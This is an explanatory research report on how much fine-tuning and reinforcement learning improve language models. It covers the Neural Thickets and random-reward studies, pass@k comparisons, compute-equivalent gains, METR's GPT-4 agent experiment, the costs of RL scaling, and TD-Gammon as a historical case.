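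Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by tuning only 13 numbers, which take up as much space as the text "Write out every step first". That is far too little space to hold a method of solving word problems, so nearly all of the ability must come from the weights that stayed fixed. It is enough space to change how the model tends to answer. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that tuning changed only the style of its answers, perhaps by making them longer.

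On harder problems, the same approach fell further short of full tuning. Across six mathematics tests, including GSM8K and AIME 2024, training 13 numbers raised the model's average score from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%, so training the 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the full gain. For the version with 3 billion weights, training 16 numbers gave less than a third of the full gain. These fractions are rough because the untuned and fully tuned scores came from another team's work.

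Larger models generally needed fewer trained parameters, so the smallest models may be harder to change by training only a few. Llama needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had learned more in pre-training that tuning could bring out.

### Random changes to the weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and did without training. They added small random changes to all of a model's weights, tested the altered copy, and repeated this many times. They then measured how often an altered copy beat the original by some margin $m$:

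$$\delta(m) = P\left[s(\theta + \epsilon) \geq s(\theta) + m\right]$$

where $s$ is the score on a task, $\theta$ the original weights and $\epsilon$ the random change. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this share rose with size. The altered copies were specialists, in that those that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. Gan and Isola concluded, in March 2026, that a thicket of task experts surrounds the weights of a large pre-trained model.

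One tuning method makes up to 5,000 altered copies of a model, scores each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50, and has those 50 vote on each new question. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat GRPO and other standard methods that used the same amount of training computation. The comparison favoured the voting method, though, because the models trained with GRPO answered each question only once. They also improved when allowed 50 votes.

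The method did not improve a 0.1-billion-weight version of GPT-2 and barely improved a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model. Large gains began at about 1.5 billion weights, and many of them came from formatting. When a strict program marked the answers, the 50 copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model scored 86.7% on GSM8K. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

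In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* and showed that the gains did not depend on changing the weights. They first altered only one layer at a time, which recovered much of the improvement on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Then they left all the weights unchanged and altered the model's logits, the scores it gives every possible token before choosing one. They added a fixed random number to each token's logit, so that each variant of the model slightly preferred some tokens to others. As before, they kept the best variants and let them vote.

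Random logits raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while altering the weights the same number of times raised it to 74.7%. Across 28 pairs of models and tasks, with 5,000 variants each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22, random logits did better on three, and altering the weights did better on three.

For a strong model, even choosing the altered copies was often unnecessary. The unchanged OLMo model reached 77.7% on MATH-500 when the researchers sampled 50 answers and took the most common one. Choosing copies helped weaker models, whose answers were too unreliable for a plain vote. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 34.3% with the best vote without selection and 37.4% with the altered copies.

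The reply undermines the main evidence for the thicket, because varied answers, selection and voting can produce the same gains without any experts in the weights. But it does not rule out such experts. Its language experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, and the effect Gan and Isola measured was strongest in larger models.

Both papers' results favour elicitation on these tasks, whichever paper is right about the weights. The model receives outside information only through the choice of variants, and picking 50 out of 5,000 takes only about 400 bits. Gan and Isola also showed that a single model can achieve most of the gain without voting. They trained one 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on answers from the 50 copies, which raised its GSM8K score from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% from voting.

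### Counting the attempts

If a model can already solve a problem now and then, sampling many answers should show it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts ($p$ = 2%) has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. Tuning that raises $p$ to 50% therefore improves the success rate greatly with one attempt but only slightly with 100. The pass@k score for a whole test is the average chance of success over its problems, with k attempts at each.

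Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models at small $k$, but the base models caught up as $k$ grew. They concluded that current training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

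In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They trained two Qwen3 base models using GRPO, without worked examples. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Attempts per problem | 4B, base | 4B, tuned | 8B, base | 8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
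| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

Training can even lower the score at large $k$. A base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time. With 100 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve both. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average score for a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but it can solve only one of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

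A base model can have a high pass@256 even if it cannot reason its way to every answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Language models guess less randomly than that, but the untuned 4-billion-weight model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts. Some of its successes at 256 attempts were probably luck, in which case the test overstates how much ability was there before tuning.

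### Going past the base model's limit

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no direct way to make a problem solvable if the model never solves it. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They chose 20 of these, wrote worked solutions with the help of a stronger teacher, and used the solutions for a little supervised fine-tuning. Then they trained with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this process for three rounds.

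A June 2026 study tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Its method raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the untuned models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, 226 became solvable. In 38 other cases, a model could no longer solve a problem it had solved before.

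The worked solutions brought in information from outside, so this is not evidence that reinforcement learning alone passes the limit. But if only 60 solutions were enough to move the limit, the missing ability was probably close to what the models could already do.

The untuned scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH-500 with one attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of the same model. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got none of the AIME 2024 problems right at the first attempt, though an older one of similar size scored 55.5% in DeepSeek's own tests. A tight limit on answer length or a strict format check could explain this. If so, some of the gain may have come from learning to finish and format an answer rather than from better reasoning.

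Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had run a cleaner test in February, in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They built artificial tasks from four unfamiliar notations, such as base-7 numbers written in letters, with rules for combining two elements into a third. They used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with up to 12 billion weights on single steps only, then tested them on problems that required two to five steps in a row.

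An untuned model failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After tuning, 22.6% of those problems became solvable, defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The success rate on the solvable problems averaged about 60%. Nobody had shown the models how to solve a multi-step problem or rewarded them for solving one.

Wang and colleagues explain the result by noting that success rates multiply across steps. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on each step completes five steps 0.24% of the time, and at 70% per step it does so about 17% of the time. They therefore regard the ability to solve the whole problem as new, even though training only improved steps the model could sometimes do already. Measured success rates on whole problems matched the product of the single-step rates fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

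But a model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time can already solve it, though rarely. It has a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, but 1,000 attempts would include a success about nine times in ten. Yue and colleagues could accept all these results and still call the change elicitation. The same may be true of the task on which ether0, the chemistry model, failed for 100 training steps before it improved.

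The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps that they had previously done well, though this mostly did not happen with Qwen. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so a decline on a few tasks can go unnoticed if the others improve enough.

### What changes in an answer

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where in an answer the tuned model makes a difference. They had the untuned 4-billion-weight model write solutions to the AIME problems, but used the tuned model's most likely next token whenever it differed from the untuned model's. The two differed at about 4% of positions.

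The mixed answers were right 18.4% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the untuned model and 19.3% for the tuned one. Changing 4% of the tokens recovered about 90% of the gain from tuning. Each changed token affects everything written after it, so a few changes can alter the whole solution. For example, the mixed answers were nearly twice as long as the untuned model's.

The tuned model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the untuned model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Since a single word cannot teach mathematics, this part of the gain must come from ability the model already had. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work found such openings in Qwen3's training data, so the word may cue the kind of text that contains careful solutions.

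The tuned model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, the score fell to 4.5%. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary words, and choosing the right one at the right point seems to have been what mattered. Making the untuned model choose its most likely answers more often did not consistently help on AIME either. So reinforcement learning did more than make the model's most likely answers even likelier, although it made few changes.

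The mixed answers also complicate the dispute over pass@k. With 256 attempts, they solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the tuned model and 61.6% for the untuned model, though the difference from the untuned model could be chance. The tuned model seems to make useful choices that don't show up in its own pass@256, because its answers have become too alike. In 16 attempts, it produced only 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the untuned model. Running both models at every step takes a lot of computation, so mixing them is a way to study training, not a practical substitute for it.

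### Random rewards

If tuning mostly brings out what is already there, the rewards may not need to carry much information. Shao, Li and colleagues tested an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by rewarding answers at random. This raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 percentage points, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of such work by Gupta and Joshi (2026). Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

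The effect was much weaker elsewhere. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues suspected that random rewards had an effect because GRPO stops reinforcing a token once it has become 20% more likely. Increases and decreases in a token's probability should cancel out under random rewards, but beyond that limit only the decreases still apply. A token with a 10% probability reaches the limit at 12%, while a token at 90% can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. Training may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, which may happen to help it with mathematics.

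The second explanation is that the test had leaked into pre-training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a new test that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. So random rewards may have helped Qwen recall answers it had seen.

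Other researchers argue that the limit's effect is too small to explain the gains, which depend on how strong the model is to begin with. If most of its answers are right, random rewards will mostly fall on right answers and do little harm. Gains on models outside the Qwen family support this view.

Leaked tests can't explain all the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards still improved some models when the arithmetic problems were newly generated. They also tested copies of OLMo-2-7B that its developers had saved during training. Early in pre-training, even correct rewards barely helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones did little. Random rewards began to produce large gains only in mid-training, a stage that follows pre-training and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data.

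To find out whether this was due to better answers or to the model itself, the researchers trained two of the saved copies on the same answers with the same random rewards. One copy came from the end of pre-training and the other from shortly after mid-training began. When both trained on answers written by the later copy, the earlier copy gained an average of 2.9 percentage points and the later copy gained 13.7. The later copy also gained more when both trained on the earlier copy's answers. So something about the later model made it easier to improve, beyond the quality of the answers.

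The instructions also mattered. When the questions were random tokens but the prompt still asked for a worked solution to a mathematics problem, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one run. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The training included no mathematics problems, so this looks like a very pure case of elicitation.

But these results are the best of many runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the right answers. In one run of the experiment with shared answers, the later copy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain across the 16 runs in that condition was only 4.5 points. Random rewards are therefore an unreliable way to tune a model. They are more useful as a warning that a gain after training does not prove the model learned from the rewards.

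This affects much of the other evidence too, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used Qwen. Results from Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 are especially doubtful because the test problems may have leaked into the model's training data. A method that works on Qwen may also do little for another model.

### What is agreed and what is not

Researchers broadly agree that the effect of tuning depends heavily on what pre-training has left in the model. The same procedure can help one model greatly and another hardly at all, even when both start with the same score. Mao and colleagues found two copies of OLMo-2 that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. With correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5%, and the best run of the other reached 55%. Very small changes can also bring out a large part of an ability, at least in mathematics, where researchers have done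 most of this work.

Training on worked solutions from a stronger model can teach a smaller one something it would not have found by itself. Researchers disagree mainly about reinforcement learning without such help. If a model used to find a solution once in several hundred attempts and now finds it most of the time, Yue and colleagues and Wang and colleagues would describe that change differently. Whether it counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the practical effect depends on who is using the model. Someone with an automatic check can run the untuned model a thousand times and keep the answer that passes, while for someone who needs a single reliable answer, the ability did not exist before tuning.

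How far reinforcement learning can go is still an open empirical question. A good test would sample the untuned model thousands of times on problems whose answers are hard to guess, then train it without outside solutions. The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest, but it used artificial tasks and only 128 attempts per problem. Researchers also disagree about why random rewards work, and nobody has tested whether random logits can match random weight changes in models with more than 7 billion weights.

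## How large are the gains, measured in computing power?

A 15-point rise on school mathematics and a 3-point rise in persuasive effect are hard to compare. To put such gains on a common scale, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain.

### How the conversion works

The calculation has four steps:

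1. Measure the score $p$ of a model trained with an amount of computation $C$, without the improvement.
2. Measure the score $p^*$ of a model trained with the same $C$, with the improvement.
3. Estimate $C'$, the training computation that a model without the improvement would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means that the change did as much for the score as training with five times the computation.

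The third step is the hard one because it requires a series of models that differ only in training computation. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and mostly searched published results for cases where a small model with an improvement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the larger model's training computation to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain.

Toolformer's developers made it by tuning GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or 20 times as many. Toolformer still scored higher than GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, so its gain on those tests is equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. The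 tuning itself took about 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of GPT-J's training.

On another set of questions, the evidence supports only a lower bound of 7 on the gain. Toolformer showed no significant gain in translation, even though it could use a translator.

Even the figure of 20 calls for caution, because GPT-J and GPT-3 came from different developers and were trained on different text, which may explain part of the result. GPT-3 also had to do arithmetic without a calculator. Tuning taught Toolformer when to use one, but the calculator supplied the answers.

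### Gains and costs

The table gives some of Davidson and colleagues' estimates, separating tuning from prompt changes and from methods that run the model many times. It shows one-time computation as a percentage of the computation used in pre-training, and running computation as a multiple of what the model needed before.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
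| **Tuning** | | | |
| Toolformer | Above 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT (GPT-3 tuned to use a web browser) | Above 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| Orca (13 billion weights, tuned on larger models' explanations) | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| Tuning on programming puzzles the model wrote itself | Above 22 on programming | 0.04% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Above 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1 |
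| **Prompting** | | | |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on one set of tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several tests | None | 10 |
| **Running the model many times** | | | |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Above 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| An agent that explores many possible actions | Above 10 on programming | None | 80 |

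In a summary of the study, Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at between 5 and 30. The three groups in the table differ in who supplies the extra computing power and when. Tuning uses it once and usually doesn't change how much the system needs to run, while someone who asks for 100 answers needs extra computing power every time.

### Where 3,900 comes from

The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT, the GPT-3 model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, comes from multiplying 30 by 130. Supervised fine-tuning improved people's ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning then improved them more than a 130-fold increase did. A footnote in the same paper multiplies 4 by 130 and gets 520, so the published figure may be several times too high even by its own method. A direct comparison could not have produced it, because the largest GPT-3 had only about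 130 times as many weights as the smallest InstructGPT.

The ratings also measured exactly what OpenAI had trained the model to improve. On three public tests, two of summarising and one of avoiding common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3, which gives a gain above 130. Most of the other tests showed little or no improvement, so the gain of 3,900 on the ratings is a poor measure of how much more capable the model had become in general.

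### When extra training doesn't help

A large compute-equivalent gain can mean that tuning worked very well, or that extra pre-training would have worked badly. One of the estimates makes this easy to see. Researchers had trained a checker to judge each step of a mathematical solution, instead of only the final answer, and the share of problems solved rose by about 8 percentage points. A model with 200 times as much pre-training did 20 points better than the original. If scores rise in a straight line each time computation is multiplied by a fixed amount, the gain is

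$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

The same 8-point improvement would have been equivalent to about 69 times more computing power if the larger model had done only 10 points better, and about 3 times more if it had done 40 points better. A similar extrapolation for Minerva, a model tuned on scientific papers, gave a figure of 1.2 million times on one mathematics test when its answer was also chosen by a vote over many attempts. Davidson and colleagues regard some of their figures for Minerva as implausible.

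This problem is common with untuned models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares base models with the best tuned models built with a similar amount of computation. The tuned scores rise fairly steadily with computation, but the untuned scores often fail to rise. If more pre-training doesn't improve the untuned score, no value of $C'$ will reach the target, so the ratio is undefined.

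The choice of models also matters. Davidson and colleagues got a gain of about 9 for step-by-step reasoning from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. With a different series of models and eight tests, most of them less mathematical, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of the tests. The result on the eighth, 0.05, is meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

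A gain measured at one size may not hold at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function $f(C)$. If the old method needs computation $C$ to reach some score, the new one needs $C/f(C)$, and a single published figure gives $f$ at only one point. This could matter a great deal for modest systems, because a figure from a larger model may overstate the gain for a smaller one. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use tools at all.

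Most of the published figures are lower bounds, so a method may have gained more on its own test than its figure shows. The figures may still be far too optimistic for someone trying a method on a new test, because they come from papers that announced a successful method. Researchers are also more likely to include a comparison with a much larger model when it makes their own model look good. Where a test offered several comparisons, Davidson and colleagues usually kept the one with the highest gain.

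### Gains that don't add up

If the gains from different techniques multiplied, a model with Toolformer's tuning, solved examples in its prompt and a trained checker would perform as if it had received more than 13,000 times as much training (20 × 26 × 26). Davidson and colleagues doubt that gains combine like this, and suspect that each further improvement on the same task adds less.

AlphaCode is a 2022 system for programming contests. Its developers added six techniques, one at a time, to a model with about a billion weights, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two techniques produced most of the increase. Three lowered the score slightly, though differences of a fraction of a point could be chance.

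*Thomson* (2026) describes a more recent case, the further tuning of Qwen3.5-397B, a model too large to count as modest. Combining four attempts at each question raised the original model's average score by 6.1 points, from 65.1 to 71.2. Tuning alone raised it by 6.8 points, to 71.9. With four attempts, the tuned model reached 73.9, less than the 78.0 it would have reached if the two gains had added up. Tuning and repeated attempts probably fixed many of the same mistakes, but tuning did so with about a quarter of the computing power per question.

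Eli and Joel extended the study for SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, and tried to estimate how fast such gains grow over time. They concluded that the data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments, above all on how well different improvements combine.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, published an experiment on how much tuning and other improvements add when applied one after another. The experiment used GPT-4, then a frontier model, as an agent that could run commands on a computer. The 195 tasks included repairing a server, building a small web service and answering questions that required research.

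| Version of GPT-4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Base model, with an example in the prompt | 5% (± 2) |
| After OpenAI's tuning (June 2023 version) | 30% (± 6) |
| With METR's improvements as well | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's tuning achieved about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR added better tools and prompts. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a copy of the model tuned on 8,947 human ratings then chose one. The 8-point gain from METR's changes was not statistically significant.

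The obvious explanation is that the first round of tuning removes the obstacles that are easiest to remove. A base model continues text and may never issue a usable command, even if it knows a lot about servers. Once it can follow instructions and use its tools, the remaining failures are harder to fix, such as a wrong diagnosis or a plan that doesn't work. The large gains on function calling in PostTrainBench fit this pattern.

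METR gave reasons why its numbers might overstate or understate the gains. The researchers had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% figure was probably too low. They had also picked tasks of suitable difficulty for their agents, and for some kinds of task they checked beforehand that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could solve at least one, which may have exaggerated the differences. On the other hand, they could tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed only supervised fine-tuning, and they left several obvious methods untried. Skills that OpenAI had not worked on might also have had more room to improve. METR expected that substantial gains remained.

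### What reasoning training added

Large gains from tuning were still possible. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a frontier model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It was probably built on the same pre-trained model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already tuned competently. The small gain from METR's last step therefore reflected the limits of the methods METR tried, not a limit on what tuning could achieve.

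Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates the compute-equivalent gain at about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and used it to estimate how much pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match its successors. The estimate relies on a few models and on guesses about which of them shared a base model. A gain of 10 would still be large for the field. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that frontier companies regularly find improvements equivalent to multiplying their computing power by about 1.2, sometimes by 2, and only occasionally by 10.

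Part of that gain comes from longer answers, which use more computing power on every question. Epoch compared two Claude models and attributed roughly equal factors to training and to longer thinking, or about 3 each if the total is 10. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues from the same two models in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that the larger boost came from longer thinking, which used about 30 times as many tokens. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the newer Claude wrote two to three times as much as the older one even with extended thinking switched off, so what Epoch counts as training already includes some extra thinking.

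About 10% of the tests that Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning training helped most in mathematics and least on tasks such as writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Its benefits are therefore much broader than those of Toolformer's tuning, but a tenfold gain still doesn't apply to everything a model does.

Newer work isolates the gains made after pre-training by comparing models whose base models are equally good. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text, does not depend on later reinforcement learning, so two models with equal loss can differ in ability only because of what came after pre-training. In Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's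 index of general capability. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149, even though GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model.

The best estimate that includes small models comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026). Ivanov took 19 downloadable reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple linear formula predicted each model's score on Epoch's capability index from two things, how well its base model predicted text and when the finished model came out:

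$$\text{score} = a + b \times \log(\text{perplexity}) + c \times \text{release date}$$

The last term measures improvement that better base models don't explain. It came to 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Not all of this improvement comes from tuning, because later models may also think for longer. With only 19 models, Ivanov could not estimate the rate for small models separately.

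An older, rougher estimate gives a somewhat smaller share. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pre-training were worth a further factor of 3 a year, on top of more than 10 a year from pre-training. Since these factors multiply, improvements after pre-training would account for up to about a third of the progress. Under both estimates, AI systems could improve a great deal without a better base model, though pre-training would still matter.

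### How tuning became expensive at the frontier

Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used roughly 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for everything after it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates how new reasoning methods changed this. A developer might previously have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on tuning. With the new methods, the developer could reach the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of tuning.

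Large gains from little computation encourage more spending on this kind of training. Epoch cites an estimate that the computation used for it could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of the computation used for pre-training, it would reach the same level as pre-training in eight months, so Epoch did not expect that pace to last much more than another year.

Ord shows why the cost then rises so quickly. Suppose each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning brings a similar benefit. The effect on the total bill depends on how large reinforcement learning already is:

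| Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training | Increase in total training computation |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times |

Ord places o1 near the start of this table, with reinforcement learning using about 1% as much computation as pre-training. By July 2025, a chart from the company xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In November 2025, Ord thought that one or two more jumps in reasoning might follow before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Ivanov's data extend eight months past that prediction, but a straight-line fit cannot show whether the gains had begun to slow.

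Counting operations also understates how much processor time reinforcement learning takes. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5 to 20% of a processor's top speed, and pre-training at 15 to 35%. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of operations would take about twice as much processor time in reinforcement learning. Counting only the final run also leaves out the failed experiments that led to it.

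### Is tuning still cheap?

The largest gains at the frontier are no longer cheap. Davidson and colleagues' figure of less than 1% of pre-training described the methods of 2022 and 2023, and a developer that spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training far exceeds it. Outside the leading companies, the sums are smaller but can still be substantial. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. For the larger model, 44% of the cost went on generating attempts, about the same share on updating the weights, and 13% on grading.

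Tuning a modest system takes far less computing power than such a run. The $7,800 spent on tuning VibeThinker-1.5B would pay for only a tiny part of one, and tuning on the thousand examples in *s1* took about seven processor-hours. For simpler kinds of tuning, computation costs very little. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) puts the cost of computation at between 0.002 and 0.03 cents per example for models with 1 to 8 billion weights. At that rate, computation for 10,000 examples would cost between 20 cents and $3, while even cheap machine-written labels would cost about $10. Human labels would cost far more, as they did in the persuasion study.

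These low prices leave out what others have already spent on the larger models that supply training answers and on the experiments behind published methods. So tuning can stay cheap for modest systems even if it becomes very expensive at the frontier, as long as frontier developers keep publishing their methods or letting others train on their models' answers.

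## Which past gains from tuning surprised forecasters?

People often call a gain from tuning surprising, but few wrote down beforehand what they expected. Of the five well-known cases in the table, only Minerva and the Olympiad result had written forecasts, and both headline results came from frontier systems. Nobody seems to have published a forecast for the small systems. The table applies the four conditions for a clear case.

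| Case | Modest system? | Cheap change? | Large gain? | Forecast beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1992) | Yes | Unclear, as it was trained from scratch | Yes | None known |
| GPT-2 playing chess (2020) | Yes | Yes | No, it played badly | None known |
| Codex (2021) | Smaller versions only | Only compared with training GPT-3 | Yes | None known |
| Minerva (2022) | Smallest version only | Only compared with pre-training | Yes | Far too low |
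| Olympiad gold (2025) | No | Not disclosed | Yes | Given low odds |

### TD-Gammon

A backgammon program cannot look far ahead because each turn can lead to several hundred positions, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. There are 21 possible dice combinations, with about 20 legal moves for each. The program has to judge positions well instead. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes two neural networks built to do this. Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad, playing at a strong intermediate level. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself.

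TD-Gammon's network takes a board position and estimates how likely each outcome of the game is. During training it chose the moves for both sides, always taking the one with the best estimate. After every move, this rule adjusted the weights $w$:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

$Y_t$ is the estimate at move $t$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\nabla_w Y_k$ is the change in the weights that would raise the estimate at move $k$ fastest. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and, one move later, 60%. The rule raises the 50% estimate and, less strongly, the ones before it. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, the estimate three moves before the 50% one is corrected about a third as strongly (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). When the game ends, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

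The weights started out random, so the first games were nonsense and could last thousands of moves. But after 200,000 games, a network with only 40 internal nodes played as well as Neurogammon, although its only input was the position of the checkers. Tesauro then added the hand-designed features that Neurogammon had used, such as the strength of a blockade, and the new version beat every earlier program. In late 1991 it lost to three leading players by 13 points over 51 games, about a quarter of a point per game. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that the best earlier commercial program would lose 0.66 points per game against such players.

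A later version lost to Robertie by a single point over 40 games. The improvement came partly from more training and partly from looking a move ahead. Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, but experts took the program seriously enough to change how they played. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. After TD-Gammon rated another move higher, slotting almost disappeared from tournaments.

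Tesauro wrote afterwards that this was "well beyond what one could have expected" from earlier work on reinforcement learning. That is an expert's judgement of what was known at the time, but nobody had made a numerical forecast. TD-Gammon counts as tuning only in a loose sense, because its network started from random weights. It is relevant because it can be compared with Neurogammon, which had the same designer and hand-designed features but a different training method.

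### Why the method did not spread quickly

Anyone who had concluded in 1995 that self-play would soon master Go would have been about twenty years too early. Tesauro suspected that backgammon was unusually well suited to the method:

- The dice force the network to see a wide range of positions. In a game without chance, a program playing itself can settle into a narrow set of games and learn a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself.
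- Backgammon games always end, even when both sides play at random. In some other games, two random players could repeat moves forever, and the network would never receive a result to learn from.
- A small change in a backgammon position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning. In chess, it can turn a win into a loss.
- Simple rules go a long way. Tesauro found that the network first learned ideas such as "exposed checkers are bad", which were already enough to beat a typical human beginner. The value of a chess piece depends much more on where the other pieces are, so equally simple rules might play worse than a beginner.

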